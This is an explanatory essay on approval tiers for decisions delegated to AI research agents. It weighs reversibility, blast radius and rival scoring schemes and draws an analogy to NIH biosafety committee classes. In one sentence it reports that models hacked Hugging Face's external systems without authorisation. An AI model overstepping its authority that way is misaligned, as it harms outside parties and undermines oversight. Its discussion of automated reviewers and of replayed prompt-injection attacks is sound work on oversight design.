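# Approval tiers for research decisions delegated to AI agents

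## AI research agents and the decisions they face

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out research over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a web browser or a compute cluster (a large pool of shared processors). It is built around a language model. Software gives the model a task, then repeatedly runs the commands the model writes and returns the results to it, until the task ends or someone stops it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents similarly, as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and that operate and take actions in an environment.

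Those actions make agents harder to manage than chatbots. A chatbot's wrong answer does nothing until a reader acts on it, whereas an agent's wrong command can tie up a thousand processors or alter code that a whole laboratory runs. An organisation using research agents therefore has to decide which actions an agent may take alone and which need somebody's agreement first. An approval tier is a class of decisions with the same rule for who must agree before they take effect.

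### A working day

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) sorts the work that its researchers give to agents into six phases, taken from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out whether removing near-duplicate documents from the training data makes a language model better at arithmetic. That project would go through all six phases.

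The agent reads the team's earlier results, drafts a plan and writes the filter in a private copy of the code. So far it has used little besides running time, but that still costs money. The second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 18, reports that the median researcher's agent use in October cost $2,400 a day at list prices, and use at the 90th percentile cost $23,000 a day.

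Next the agent queues a dozen short tests on the cluster, tying up processors that other people want to use. The results are noisy, and a clean answer needs the same tests at twenty times the size, which is more compute than the team lets anyone use without asking. The agent also traces one odd result to a fault in the data loader, the code that every team uses to feed text to its models. The fix is only four lines, but once it goes into the shared library, every job that starts afterwards will behave a little differently, including experiments run by people who don't know about the duplicate filter.

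By afternoon the filter has done better in the larger tests. The agent can now propose a training run for the model that the team's work will depend on in the coming months, or start the run itself if its credentials allow. By evening it has a write-up that a colleague would like to post publicly. The colleague could delete the post later, but people may already have read it.

AI research agents therefore face five decisions that commit resources or change something others use: launching an experiment, using compute above a limit, merging shared code, starting a training run and releasing a finding. These can overlap. Many experiments train a small model and throw it away, so "training run" here means only a run whose product other people will use or build on. Many small launches can also add up to heavy compute use. iXBT's Russian-language account of OpenAI's November figures, *ИИ-агенты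 OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen.

### Four tiers

Nobody can put every choice an agent makes before a person. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time. That comes to roughly a thousand decisions a day per running agent. Presumably most of them are on the level of which file to open. Four tiers are enough to sort the ones that matter more:

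1. Act alone. The agent goes ahead, and the ordinary logs are the only record.
2. Act and report. The agent goes ahead and tells a named person, who can stop or reverse the action.
3. One person approves first. Nothing takes effect until a named person signs off on that specific action.
4. An independent body approves first. Nothing takes effect until a group outside the team that wants the result has agreed.

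The scale is illustrative. It comes from no law, standard or laboratory policy, and an organisation could sensibly work with three tiers or six.

If the named person doesn't respond, an action under "act and report" stands, while an action under "one person approves first" has to wait. Waiting wastes a lot of time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle until a person responds. The next tier requires approval from an independent body, which keeps the decision away from people under deadline pressure, so a team leader who needs the run finished by Friday can be the one person who approves but can't be the independent body.

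An action approved by an automated reviewer, meaning an AI system that approves, blocks or flags another agent's actions, still belongs to "act alone" or "act and report" if no person agreed to it, however good the reviewer is. Mint reports that Anthropic passes every agent action on its most-used internal platform through such a reviewer before execution, and that the reviewer blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August.

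### Rights, abilities and instructions

A tier allots a decision right, which is the recognised authority to settle a given question within an organisation. This authority is separate from the ability to do the task, though the two are easily confused. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed unaided in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. These differences are a good reason to check an agent's launches more closely than its monitoring. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds a further reason for checking, noting that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct. But success rates don't determine who has authority, and even an agent that launched training runs flawlessly would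 not thereby gain the right to decide whose processors to take.

Agents can also be capable of actions they have no authority to take. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, a startup. Nobody at Hugging Face had authorized the models to do this.

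An instruction can set a goal without settling what an agent may do to reach it. "Get the arithmetic score up by Friday" doesn't specify whether the agent may spend the month's compute on the task. A person also can't give an agent authority they don't have. If a new researcher isn't allowed to merge code into the shared library, she can't authorize an agent to merge it for her, even if the agent's credentials work.

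### How far delegation has gone

Anthropic published the most widely reported figures on September 17, 2026. They use a six-level automation scale, also from Epoch AI. Raj explains the most important levels in *AI is now building AI*. At AL0 the AI plays no part. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At AL5 it works with no person in the loop. AL1 and AL2 fall between no involvement and collaboration.

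By Anthropic's count, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 (collaboration) or higher, so roughly two-thirds was collaborative. Anthropic rated none of the measured areas AL5.

OpenAI instead counts hours of agent running time, with eight hours making one agent workday. OpenAI wrote in September that its research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in mid-August. The November figure is 5.7, but accounts differ on the denominator. Pistillo and colleagues give it in one place as 5.7 agent workdays for every human workday. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives it as 5.7 per researcher per calendar day, eleven times the level of May. If Infobae is right and people work five days in seven, the November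 figure would be about eight per human workday. The 3.1 and 5.7 figures should not be used to calculate a growth rate until OpenAI's units are clear. Running time also measures effort rather than results, so the total includes hours that agents spend stuck in a loop.

All of these figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic built its index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. OpenAI warns that its agents' success rates may have risen partly because researchers changed which tasks they delegate.

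The closest thing to an outside check came in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That finding concerns the pace of development and doesn't verify the 26%, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's report before publication. The upward trend is easier to believe than the exact shares, since two competitors that measure differently both report steep growth within the year.

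### Execution, review and decision-making

The share of work that AI agents do is a poor measure of who makes the decisions. Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divide the work that companies delegate to agents into execution, review and decision-making. Execution covers tasks such as writing research code and filtering training data. Review means checking the quality of agents' work and watching their behaviour for signs of harm. Decision-making consists of direction-setting, which means choosing research questions and experiments, and authorisation, which means approving go/no-go decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong.

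They find execution close to fully delegated, citing Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company was merging in November 2026. Review is also increasingly delegated, with people reading only a small fraction of what agents do. Decision-making is the least delegated. People still set the higher-level directions, and senior staff such as chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees make the consequential approvals.

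That finding rests on what the companies have chosen to publish, but it is a concession that deserves some weight, because Pistillo and colleagues wrote to warn policymakers about how fast people are leaving the loop. In their executive summary, they go further than their evidence when they take the 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents. AL4 by definition includes a person who supervises, corrects and approves the output. As they say in a footnote, AL4 plausibly removes the need for people to make the granular decisions along the way, such as whether to launch another small experiment. Starting a major training run is not a granular decision, and it remains unclear which decisions of that size companies promise to keep with people for good.

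OpenAI says that its people also set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. It reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the tokens (word fragments) its agents generate. That is limited evidence of how much the agents decide, because authorising a training run can take a single word.

Infobae reports that, in interviews, OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers working on later-stage training and safety monitoring still credited people with all of the ideas they named. In one Anthropic project that Pistillo and colleagues cite, agents designed every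 experiment, and the only meaningful role left to a person was setting the direction. Direction-setting has started to shift to agents in particular projects and conversations, but there is little published evidence of agents granting major approvals.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. For example, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-scoped task.

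Their five levels are defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To show that the level is a real choice, they vary only the role and keep the model, its tools and the request the same. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the work, and the agent suggests search queries. A collaborator drafts a plan and splits the tasks with the agent, and can take over at any time. A consultant leaves the planning and the work to the agent, which comes back for preferences and feedback. The consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes but can't take over.

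Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to act intentionally and depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day without supervision but has only a calculator is high in autonomy and low in agency. A laboratory can control the two separately. It can limit agency by withholding the credentials for the training cluster, or limit autonomy by granting the credentials but requiring the agent to ask before using them.

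The levels don't translate directly into approval tiers because they describe a user's role across a whole task, while a tier applies to a single decision. The agent in the duplicate-filter example would pass through several tiers in one day. The "user" in the levels may also be another AI system, so a second agent could approve every proposal without any human involvement. This is why the tiers specify that the approver must be a person.

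It is harder to say how long a company can keep capability and autonomy apart under competition. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a research process runs only as fast as its slowest stage. As agents speed up everything else, each remaining human step accounts for more of the total delay, so removing it gains more time than removing the one before. A laboratory can still choose to keep the step, but it gives up more speed by doing so each time its agents improve. The pressure to drop the step is greatest when the laboratory believes a rival has already done so.

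## Reversibility and blast radius as grounds for asking first

A laboratory that keeps only some of its approval steps usually starts choosing them by looking at two properties of the action, reversibility and blast radius. Reversibility is how fully and quickly someone can undo the action's effects, and how much money or effort that takes. Blast radius is how many systems, people or later results the action can damage if it is wrong. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, use nearly the same pair, reversibility and impact, to decide which actions a person sees. Their design first blocks dangerous actions, then lets low-risk actions through, and sends everything else to a person.

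### What the two terms exclude

An action's reversibility and blast radius don't depend on how likely the agent is to make a mistake. OpenAI's agents usually fail when they try to launch training runs unaided, but a failed launch of a small throwaway model leaves little to clean up. An agent that deletes the wrong file only once in ten thousand attempts still can't restore that file. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) separates these properties from the likelihood of error by classifying each action on the assumption that it goes exactly as requested.

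Severity is the harm that each affected person or system suffers, whereas blast radius is the number affected. A misspelt word in a notice to ten thousand employees has a wide blast radius but almost no severity. Losing a doctoral student's only data set harms one person badly. Reversible actions can also be severe, because the harm may occur before the action is reversed.

Ease of checking is how little effort it takes to tell whether an action was right. It differs from reversibility, since a four-line code change may take a minute to revert but a week to judge. The two are still connected, because people notice mistakes later when the work is hard to check.

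*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also keeps these properties separate in its rules for automating software work, which use five criteria: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and exposure to adversaries. Reversibility comes first, on the grounds that it "converts an error into a cost". That is true only if someone notices the error and can bear that cost.

### Three quantities inside reversibility

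"Reversible" is too coarse a label for setting approval rules. It covers three quantities: the time *t* until someone notices the error, the cost *u* of undoing it, and the damage *d* that remains afterwards. The total loss from an error is then

loss = *u*(*t*) + *d*(*t*)

and both terms usually grow with *t*. Blast radius affects how fast they grow. A fault in code that forty jobs use creates more to repair each day than a fault in code that one job uses.

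The burden of undoing a change includes the wait for recovery. Google's guide to resilient systems measures that wait until the last affected component has recovered, which may be long after an engineer has made the fix. Undoing a change also carries risks. *Design for Recovery* (Joyner, McCune and colleagues) warns that rolling back an unstable release may bring back security holes that the release had closed.

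Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full; whoever acted must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help; and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup can satisfy the first condition, but it cannot undo a disclosure to an outsider, which violates the third.

Their experiments show that an undo can correctly restore a saved state and still erase someone else's later work. In one set, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited a different paragraph, and the experimenters restored the saved original. In all four variants, the restored file matched the original and the colleague's work was lost. A method that merged the two sets of changes kept the colleague's paragraph. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge stopped and left the conflict for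 a person to resolve. Similarly, deleting a newly created database table also erased a row that someone had since added.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, each with a default policy:

- No effect on outside state: act autonomously.
- Restorable: act, then notify.
- Compensable, meaning that a further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost: ask, or draw on a budget that someone has approved in advance.
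- Hard to recover, because recovery needs a person, an outside process or unbounded effort: ask each time.
- Irreversible: never act autonomously.

These correspond fairly well to the tiers from "act alone" to "one person approves first". None of them requires an independent body. An action's reversibility can justify a second look, but the reason for using an outside approver is conflicts of interest, which reversibility doesn't reveal.

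The scheme's labels are less certain than they appear. Sufi, a coauthor, reviewed a sample of the project's draft labels with AI assistance. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the drafts, 67 were higher and six were lower. This review can't establish which labels were right, because he was the only reviewer and mostly approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. But the disagreements often depended on assumptions about who might have observed a change and who could perform the recovery, so a written rule should state both assumptions beside the label.

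### Where the ideas come from

The economic argument for caution about irreversible choices goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers the development of wild land. A society that waits to build on a valley can still build if it learns that the valley is ordinary, but a society that builds can't get the valley back if it later learns that it was precious.

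Suppose a society can develop a valley now, yielding 5 in the first period and 60 in the second, or leave it wild and decide again in the second period. The wild valley will then be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal odds. Developing now yields 65. If the society waits but learns nothing, the wild valley is worth only 50 on average, so the best it can do is develop in the second period for 60, and developing now is better. But if it learns the valley's true value before the second period, it can keep the valley in the good case (100) and develop it in the bad one (60), for an average of 80, which is 15 more than developing now. The increase in the value of waiting from 60 to 80 is the quasi-option value, often shortened to option value. This result doesn't depend on risk aversion.

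The OECD names three requirements for waiting to have value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. The last is easy to overlook when designing approvals. If the approver knows no more than the agent and no new information will arrive during the pause, delaying an irreversible action gains nothing. *Information and the concept of option value* finds that some of the theory's conclusions need modification when development can be partial rather than all-or-nothing. An agent can often commit partially, for instance by releasing a change to one team before the rest.

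Managers know a simpler version of this idea from Amazon. In a shareholder letter reprinted in Old School Value's *Jeff Bezos Letter Better than Warren Buffett's?*, Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, calls consequential and irreversible decisions one-way doors and says they should be made slowly, with much consultation. He says most decisions are reversible, or two-way doors, and that individuals or small groups should make them quickly. Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016) links this to his complaint about one-size-fits-all decision-making in large companies. In Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, Bezos later recommended a lightweight process for reversible decisions.

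The door metaphor leaves out how long a mistake can go unnoticed. A person who walks through a door sees the room at once and can turn back, but a team may use a faulty data filter for weeks before anyone suspects it. In a more recent shareholder letter, Amazon also adds the condition that walking back through a two-way door has few ramifications, if any. By that standard, a change to shared code may be a one-way door even though reverting it takes one command.

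The term "blast radius" is borrowed from reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large computer services running. Averdunk, an engineer at IBM, defines it as the extent of impact that a bad configuration change or system failure can have. Engineers estimate it in advance, and slides from a USENIX conference recommend doing so by working from each way a service can fail to the worst-case impact. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius* is a chapter on deliberately breaking parts of a live system to test it. It opens with the Chernobyl accident, which began as a safety test, on a working reactor, of backup power for the coolant pumps.

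Blast radius and reversibility can both include how quickly a system recovers. *Blast Radius Reduction for Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (Tang, 2024) describes reducing blast radius in space, by isolating parts of a system from each other, and in time, by recovering quickly. Using "blast radius" only for how far the damage can spread, and *t* for how long it lasts, avoids counting recovery speed twice.

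### Four actions with numbers

The figures below are illustrative and assume that one processor costs $2.50 an hour. The sandboxed experiment runs on eight processors for two hours, in an isolated environment that can't alter shared files or reach the internet. The checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights at some point in training, took 1,000 processors five days to produce. The data filter is the duplicate filter from the earlier example, after a team moved it into the shared library. Two jobs a day use it, and each job costs $5,000 on average.

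| Action | Time until noticed | Cost of undoing | Damage that remains | Blast radius | Approval tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sandboxed experiment | 2 hours | Nothing; delete the output | $40 of compute | 1 project | Act alone |
| Deleting the only copy of a checkpoint | 14 days | Impossible; training a substitute costs $300,000 | Loss of the original weights | 2 projects | One person approves first |
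| Changing the shared data filter | 20 days | $200,000 to rerun 40 jobs | Decisions based on the faulty results | 40 jobs | One person approves first |
| Publishing a post | 1 day | $500 to withdraw and correct it | Whatever readers learned or copied | 5,000 readers, with no upper limit | One person approves first; an independent body if the content is sensitive |

Only the sandboxed experiment meets all of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration. Nobody saved a copy of the deleted checkpoint's weights, other teams' jobs have already used the changed filter, and outsiders have read the post.

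Training a substitute checkpoint compensates for losing the original but doesn't restore it. If the team kept the original's data and code, the new model will behave much like the old one, but it won't be the same model, so the team can't use it to re-examine an odd result from the original. Whether a $300,000 substitute is acceptable depends on what the team wanted the checkpoint for.

Some of these tiers are easy to change. If the agent first copies the checkpoint to low-cost storage and confirms that the copy is complete, it can delete the working version and report afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi allow this kind of downgrade but cancel it if the copy fails. A sensible step for the filter is to add a test that catches faults early. If someone notices a fault on the first day, only two jobs need rerunning, at a cost of $10,000. The post has no comparable fix, because people will still have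 read it even if the agent saved a draft.

### When the criteria disagree

Deleting the checkpoint is irreversible but affects only two projects, while changing the filter affects forty jobs but can be undone. If the agent had to ask before every irreversible action, it would stop constantly, because the processor-hours it uses can't be recovered. If approval depended only on blast radius, the agent could delete the checkpoint without asking.

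One response is to combine the criteria into a single score. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) does this in GuardedAct, a system that repairs failing computer services. It calculates a rollback confidence for each possible repair:

RC = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

Here *B* is the action's blast radius, *B*max is the largest blast radius among the repairs being considered, and *r* is a reversibility score from 0 to 1. After calibration against 30 hand-labelled recoveries, the system scores a configuration rollback at 0.90 and a restart at 0.10. By default, it carries out any action with an RC of at least 0.6 and sends the rest to a person.

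Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a good score on one can cancel a bad score on the other. If the checkpoint deletion has a blast radius of 2, against a maximum of 40, and a reversibility of zero, its RC is 0.95. If the filter change has a blast radius of 40 and the reversibility of a configuration rollback, its RC is 0.90. The agent would carry out both without asking. Any action with *r* of 0.6 or more passes, however far its damage could spread, and so does any action whose blast radius is at most 40% of the largest on the list, even if it is irreversible. The deletion would go to a person if it were the only candidate, but would run without approval if the filter change were also on the list. GuardedAct was built for outages, where its trade-offs may be reasonable, but its formula shouldn't set approval tiers for research.

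Two separate limits work better, and exceeding either should require approval. For an irreversible action with a small blast radius, the limit should be on the value of what is permanently lost. The agent can delete the output of a $40 experiment but should ask before deleting a $300,000 checkpoint. For a reversible action with a large blast radius, the limit should be on how long a fault could go unnoticed. If a fault in the filter would trigger an alarm within minutes, the agent can make the change and report it. If the fault could go unnoticed for weeks, a person should review the change first. How high to set each limit depends on how burdensome it is to ask.

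### Hard cases

An agent with three copies of a checkpoint can delete two of them reversibly, because a copy survives, but deleting the third is irreversible. Any fixed label for the delete command would therefore be wrong in some cases, so the agent's software has to classify each deletion based on which copies exist at that moment.

A sequence of actions can also leak information. Once an agent has read any data in a session, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any later action that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. Their rule would have required approval for that action in all 29 cases, while a simpler rule that distinguished reading from writing would have done so in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs,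 their rule would have added nine approval requests to the simpler rule's 1,895. All eleven additional catches depended on treating fetching a web page as a possible leak, and nobody tested how the agents or their users would have behaved after a pause.

*The Controllability Trap* (2026), a governance proposal for military AI agents, uses an irreversibility budget to limit the cumulative effect of an agent's actions. Every action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible), and the agent must pause for human reauthorisation when its running total reaches a limit. With a limit of 1, an agent whose steps each score 0.02 would stop after fifty. This catches many small irreversible steps but can miss reversible ones that become hard to undo together. For example, an agent might make two hundred edits to a shared library, each scored 0 because it is easy to revert at the time.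 A month later, other people's work depends on all of them and undoing them would take weeks, but the total is still zero. A periodic review of the combined change would catch this. Huang and Zhou address actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous" with nested limits on files, networks, request rates and spending, which cap the damage even if the steps were scored incorrectly.

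Suppose an agent edits the shared filter so that it wrongly removes most documents containing tables. Rebuilding the data set might cost $2,000. But if a laboratory has trained a $300,000 model on that data, then used the model's outputs to train two more at the same price, correcting the filter won't fix those three models. Retraining them as well brings the full repair to $902,000. The blast radius includes models that didn't exist when the agent made the edit, so nobody could have counted them accurately at the time. The cheapest point for a further check is just before the first expensive model trains on the data, when only the data set would need rebuilding.

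The sandboxed experiment had the best scores in the table, but a sandbox contains only the agent's effects on files and machines. If the experiment wrongly shows that removing duplicates helps arithmetic, and four researchers build on that result for three months, they lose a combined year of work. Requiring approval for every $40 experiment would do little to prevent this, because the approver can't know the result in advance. The decision with the large blast radius is committing people to the experiment's conclusion, so it makes more sense to repeat the experiment first.

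Waiting for approval can cause losses that can't be undone, though approval rules tend to treat it as safe. The OECD points out that both the benefits a decision forgoes and the costs it commits to may be irreversible, so option value doesn't always favour delay. If a training run on 1,000 processors starts producing nonsense at midnight and the approver wakes at eight, waiting wastes $20,000. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. When there is too little time, a person can't approve each action, so the choice is between automating without that approval and not automating. In research, the agent can often take a cheap holding action, such as saving the run's state and pausing it, then ask whether to restart or abandon the run. A laboratory can authorise such steps in advance because they keep both choices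 open.

### Rival criteria

MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI* instead sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how far the data leave the answer open, and risk is the consequence of getting it wrong. Risk includes reversibility, so low-risk decisions have little impact and are reversible, while high-risk ones have significant impact and are often harder to reverse. The scheme has no clear place for a change that has a large impact but is easy to undo, such as the filter.

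The two approaches differ most on the checkpoint deletion. If a written policy specifies which checkpoints to delete, the decision has low ambiguity and high risk, and MIT CISR would let an agent handle it within guardrails while people deal with exceptions. A reversibility test would still require approval if the agent is about to destroy the only copy. MIT CISR based its framework on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, which are good evidence of how managers divide up decisions but not of whether the division prevents serious errors. Ambiguity still matters, because a clear rule lets a person approve a whole class of actions in advance.

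In *How much can you delegate to agents?*, the software company PostHog bases an agent's autonomy on how easy its work is to check and to undo. Work that is easy to check and undo can run unattended, while the agent remains an assistant on work that is hard to check and undo. Work that is easy to check but hard to undo needs a safety gate, and work that is hard to check but easy to undo needs a person's review. Under this scheme, a sandboxed experiment with a subtle design would get more human attention than its tiny blast radius warrants. The extra attention would be a drawback for routine tests, but it would help with wrong results that steer months of work, which reversibility and blast radius handled badly.

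If the filter has good tests and is easy to revert, PostHog's two questions would allow an agent to change it unattended, without anyone counting the jobs that depend on it. PostHog is more careful in practice. When an engineer used an agent to rewrite a component that touches every query, the company first ran the new version alongside the old one and then switched over in stages. In a footnote to the guide, PostHog excludes scale as a factor, apparently meaning the number of agents at work, and claims that scale needs no separate attention once each task has the right level of autonomy, but the two hundred small edits are a counterexample.

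Other guidance for agents uses risk, reversibility and sensitivity as criteria. Sensitivity covers cases that the other pairs handle badly. An agent that opens a colleague's private messages, or the answers to an unreleased safety test, changes nothing and damages no system, so it scores well on reversibility and blast radius. It would probably pass PostHog's questions too, since there is nothing to undo. A sensitivity rule would stop the agent before it reads the material, but only if someone has already marked it as sensitive.

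## How biosafety committees sort experiments by hazard

Laboratory biologists have sorted hazardous experiments in advance for nearly fifty years. In the United States, the main rules are the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules, last revised in April 2024. They cover DNA and RNA that researchers have joined together or synthesised, and the cells, organisms and viruses that contain these molecules. An institution that accepts NIH money for such research must follow the rules in all its research of this kind, including projects that others fund, or risk losing the NIH money.

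Before an experiment starts, the researcher works out which of six classes it belongs to. The class determines who has to agree.

### Six classes of experiment

| Class | Typical experiment | Who must agree | Nearest approval tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| III-A | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug that controls disease, if it isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally | The NIH Director and the local committee, after at least 15 days of public comment | An independent body approves first |
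| III-B | Cloning the gene for an extremely potent toxin, such as botulinum | An NIH office and the local committee | An independent body approves first |
| III-C | Putting engineered genetic material into human participants | The local committee and any other responsible regulator | An independent body approves first |
| III-D | Modifying a disease-causing microbe, or growing more than 10 litres of culture | The local committee | An independent body approves first |
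| III-E | Creating a genetically altered mouse that needs only basic containment | Nobody beforehand; the committee receives notice at the start and reviews it afterwards | Act and report |
| III-F | Handling DNA in a test tube, outside any cell or virus | Nobody | Act alone |

Some boundaries are exact. A toxin gene belongs in III-B if the toxin's median lethal dose, the amount that kills half the animals exposed to it, is below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. The drug-resistance class takes more judgment, because someone has to decide whether the new resistance could make a disease harder to control. A committee that is unsure can ask NIH.

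An experiment may fit two classes, so NIH specifies in advance which one applies. Classes III-A, III-B and III-C take precedence over all others. An experiment that matches both the exempt list and III-D, the ordinary committee class, is exempt.

The notice class, III-E, comes closest to "act and report". The researcher signs the same registration document required for experiments that need prior approval, and files it with the committee when the work begins. The committee must still review and approve the proposal, but the experiment runs in the meantime, so notice is a late form of approval. It suits these experiments because they need only the lowest level of containment, so little is likely to go wrong before the committee meets.

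None of the classes matches a tier in which one person approves the work before it starts. A single committee member can't approve research on the committee's behalf, as NIH (2026) confirms in a table comparing its current rules with a proposed replacement. Researchers either start an experiment on their own judgment or wait for the whole committee to approve it.

Notice is also the default, because any covered experiment that fits none of the other classes goes into III-E. This is generous to new kinds of work. But NIH also forbids committees to authorise experiments that the Guidelines don't explicitly cover until NIH has set the containment requirements, so a researcher with an unfamiliar experiment could argue for either rule. The Guidelines are also inconsistent about whether III-E experiments need prior approval. The description of III-E says they don't, but the list of the lead researcher's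 duties includes them among the experiments that must wait for it. An AI laboratory that writes its tiers into several documents could easily create the same conflict.

Experiments can move to lighter review as experience accumulates. Once the NIH Director has approved a drug-resistance experiment, a later one may skip the Director's review if NIH staff determine that it is equivalent, with no substantive differences and no relevant new information. In 2019, NIH also streamlined its oversight of human gene transfer, where existing regulation already covered some of the reports NIH was requesting.

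### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Two scales feed these decisions. Risk groups rank microbes by the danger they pose to a healthy adult:

- Risk Group 1 microbes aren't associated with disease.
- Risk Group 2 microbes cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat.
- Risk Group 3 microbes cause serious or lethal disease, for which prevention or treatment may exist.
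- Risk Group 4 microbes are likely to cause serious or lethal disease, usually with no prevention or treatment available.

Biosafety levels, also numbered from 1 to 4, describe the laboratory. Each level combines working practices, safety equipment and building design, and level 4 is the strictest.

A pathogen's risk group and the biosafety level for working with it often match, but they don't have to. Dengue virus belongs to Risk Group 2 and researchers may grow it at level 2, but NIH recommends stronger containment when they use it to infect animals. With HIV, level 2 is enough for blood specimens, but concentrated virus calls for level 3 practices and equipment inside a level 2 facility, and industrial volumes need a level 3 facility. The committee therefore starts from the risk group and adjusts containment for what the researcher plans to do, though NIH concedes that risk assessment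 is "ultimately a subjective process".

The starting point is less clear for an organism assembled from several sources. NIH suggests beginning with the highest risk group among the sources and assuming that every sequence will work as it did in its original host. The committee also has to consider whether the combination could be more dangerous than any of its parts.

The level of containment an experiment needs can change its approval class. Work with a genetically altered mouse at level 1 requires only notice to the committee, but if the mouse needs level 2, the committee must approve the work first. An AI laboratory could also tie approval to containment, with lighter approval for an experiment that runs in a stronger sandbox. In biology, however, the people who would benefit from such a trade usually can't approve it themselves. Local committees may demand more containment than NIH specifies,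 but with a few exceptions only NIH can agree to less.

### Who sits on the committee

The local committee, called an institutional biosafety committee, has at least five members, who together must be able to judge the safety of the research and identify risks to public health or the environment. An institution must add a biological safety officer if it works at level 3 or 4, grows more than 10 litres of culture, or uses gene drives (genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows). The officer inspects laboratories and investigates accidents, so the committee doesn't depend entirely on what applicants write.

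At least two committee members must have no other tie to the institution. NIH says they represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment, and gives local public health officials as an example. Neighbours would share the harm if an organism escaped, but they get no credit if the experiment succeeds. Outside members also have less reason to trade favours with applicants. The conflict-of-interest rule bars members from reviewing projects they work on or have a direct financial interest in, but it doesn't bar a scientist who will later want the applicant's vote for her own project.

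Two outsiders on a committee of five can't outvote the other three, so their influence depends on the questions they ask and on whether anyone outside can read the answers.

### One protocol from registration to accident

Suppose a laboratory wants to insert the gene for a fluorescent protein into dengue virus and watch the infection spread through cultured cells. Dengue is a Risk Group 2 virus, so the committee must approve the experiment before it begins. The lead researcher submits a registration that gives the source of the DNA, the nature of the inserted sequence, the host and vector, the protein the gene will produce, and the planned containment. The committee makes its own assessment of the containment, reviews the facilities and the staff's training, and tells the researcher its decision.

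While it waits for approval, the laboratory can design the sequence and order supplies, because NIH defines the start of research as the moment when the engineered material enters an organism, cell or virus. After approval, the laboratory can repeat the infection as often as the protocol allows without asking again.

Six months later the team wants to infect mice. This is a modification, so the committee must approve it before it begins and will probably ask for stronger containment. Then a researcher pricks her finger with a contaminated needle. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the laboratory must immediately tell NIH and the committee about an overt exposure at biosafety level 2. It has 30 days to report other significant problems, violations and accidents.

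### What outsiders can learn about performance

In March 2025, NIH announced that institutions must publicly post the approved minutes of biosafety committee meetings held on or after June 1, 2025 (University of Maine, 2025). Previously, anyone who wanted to know how a committee had decided had to ask for its minutes.

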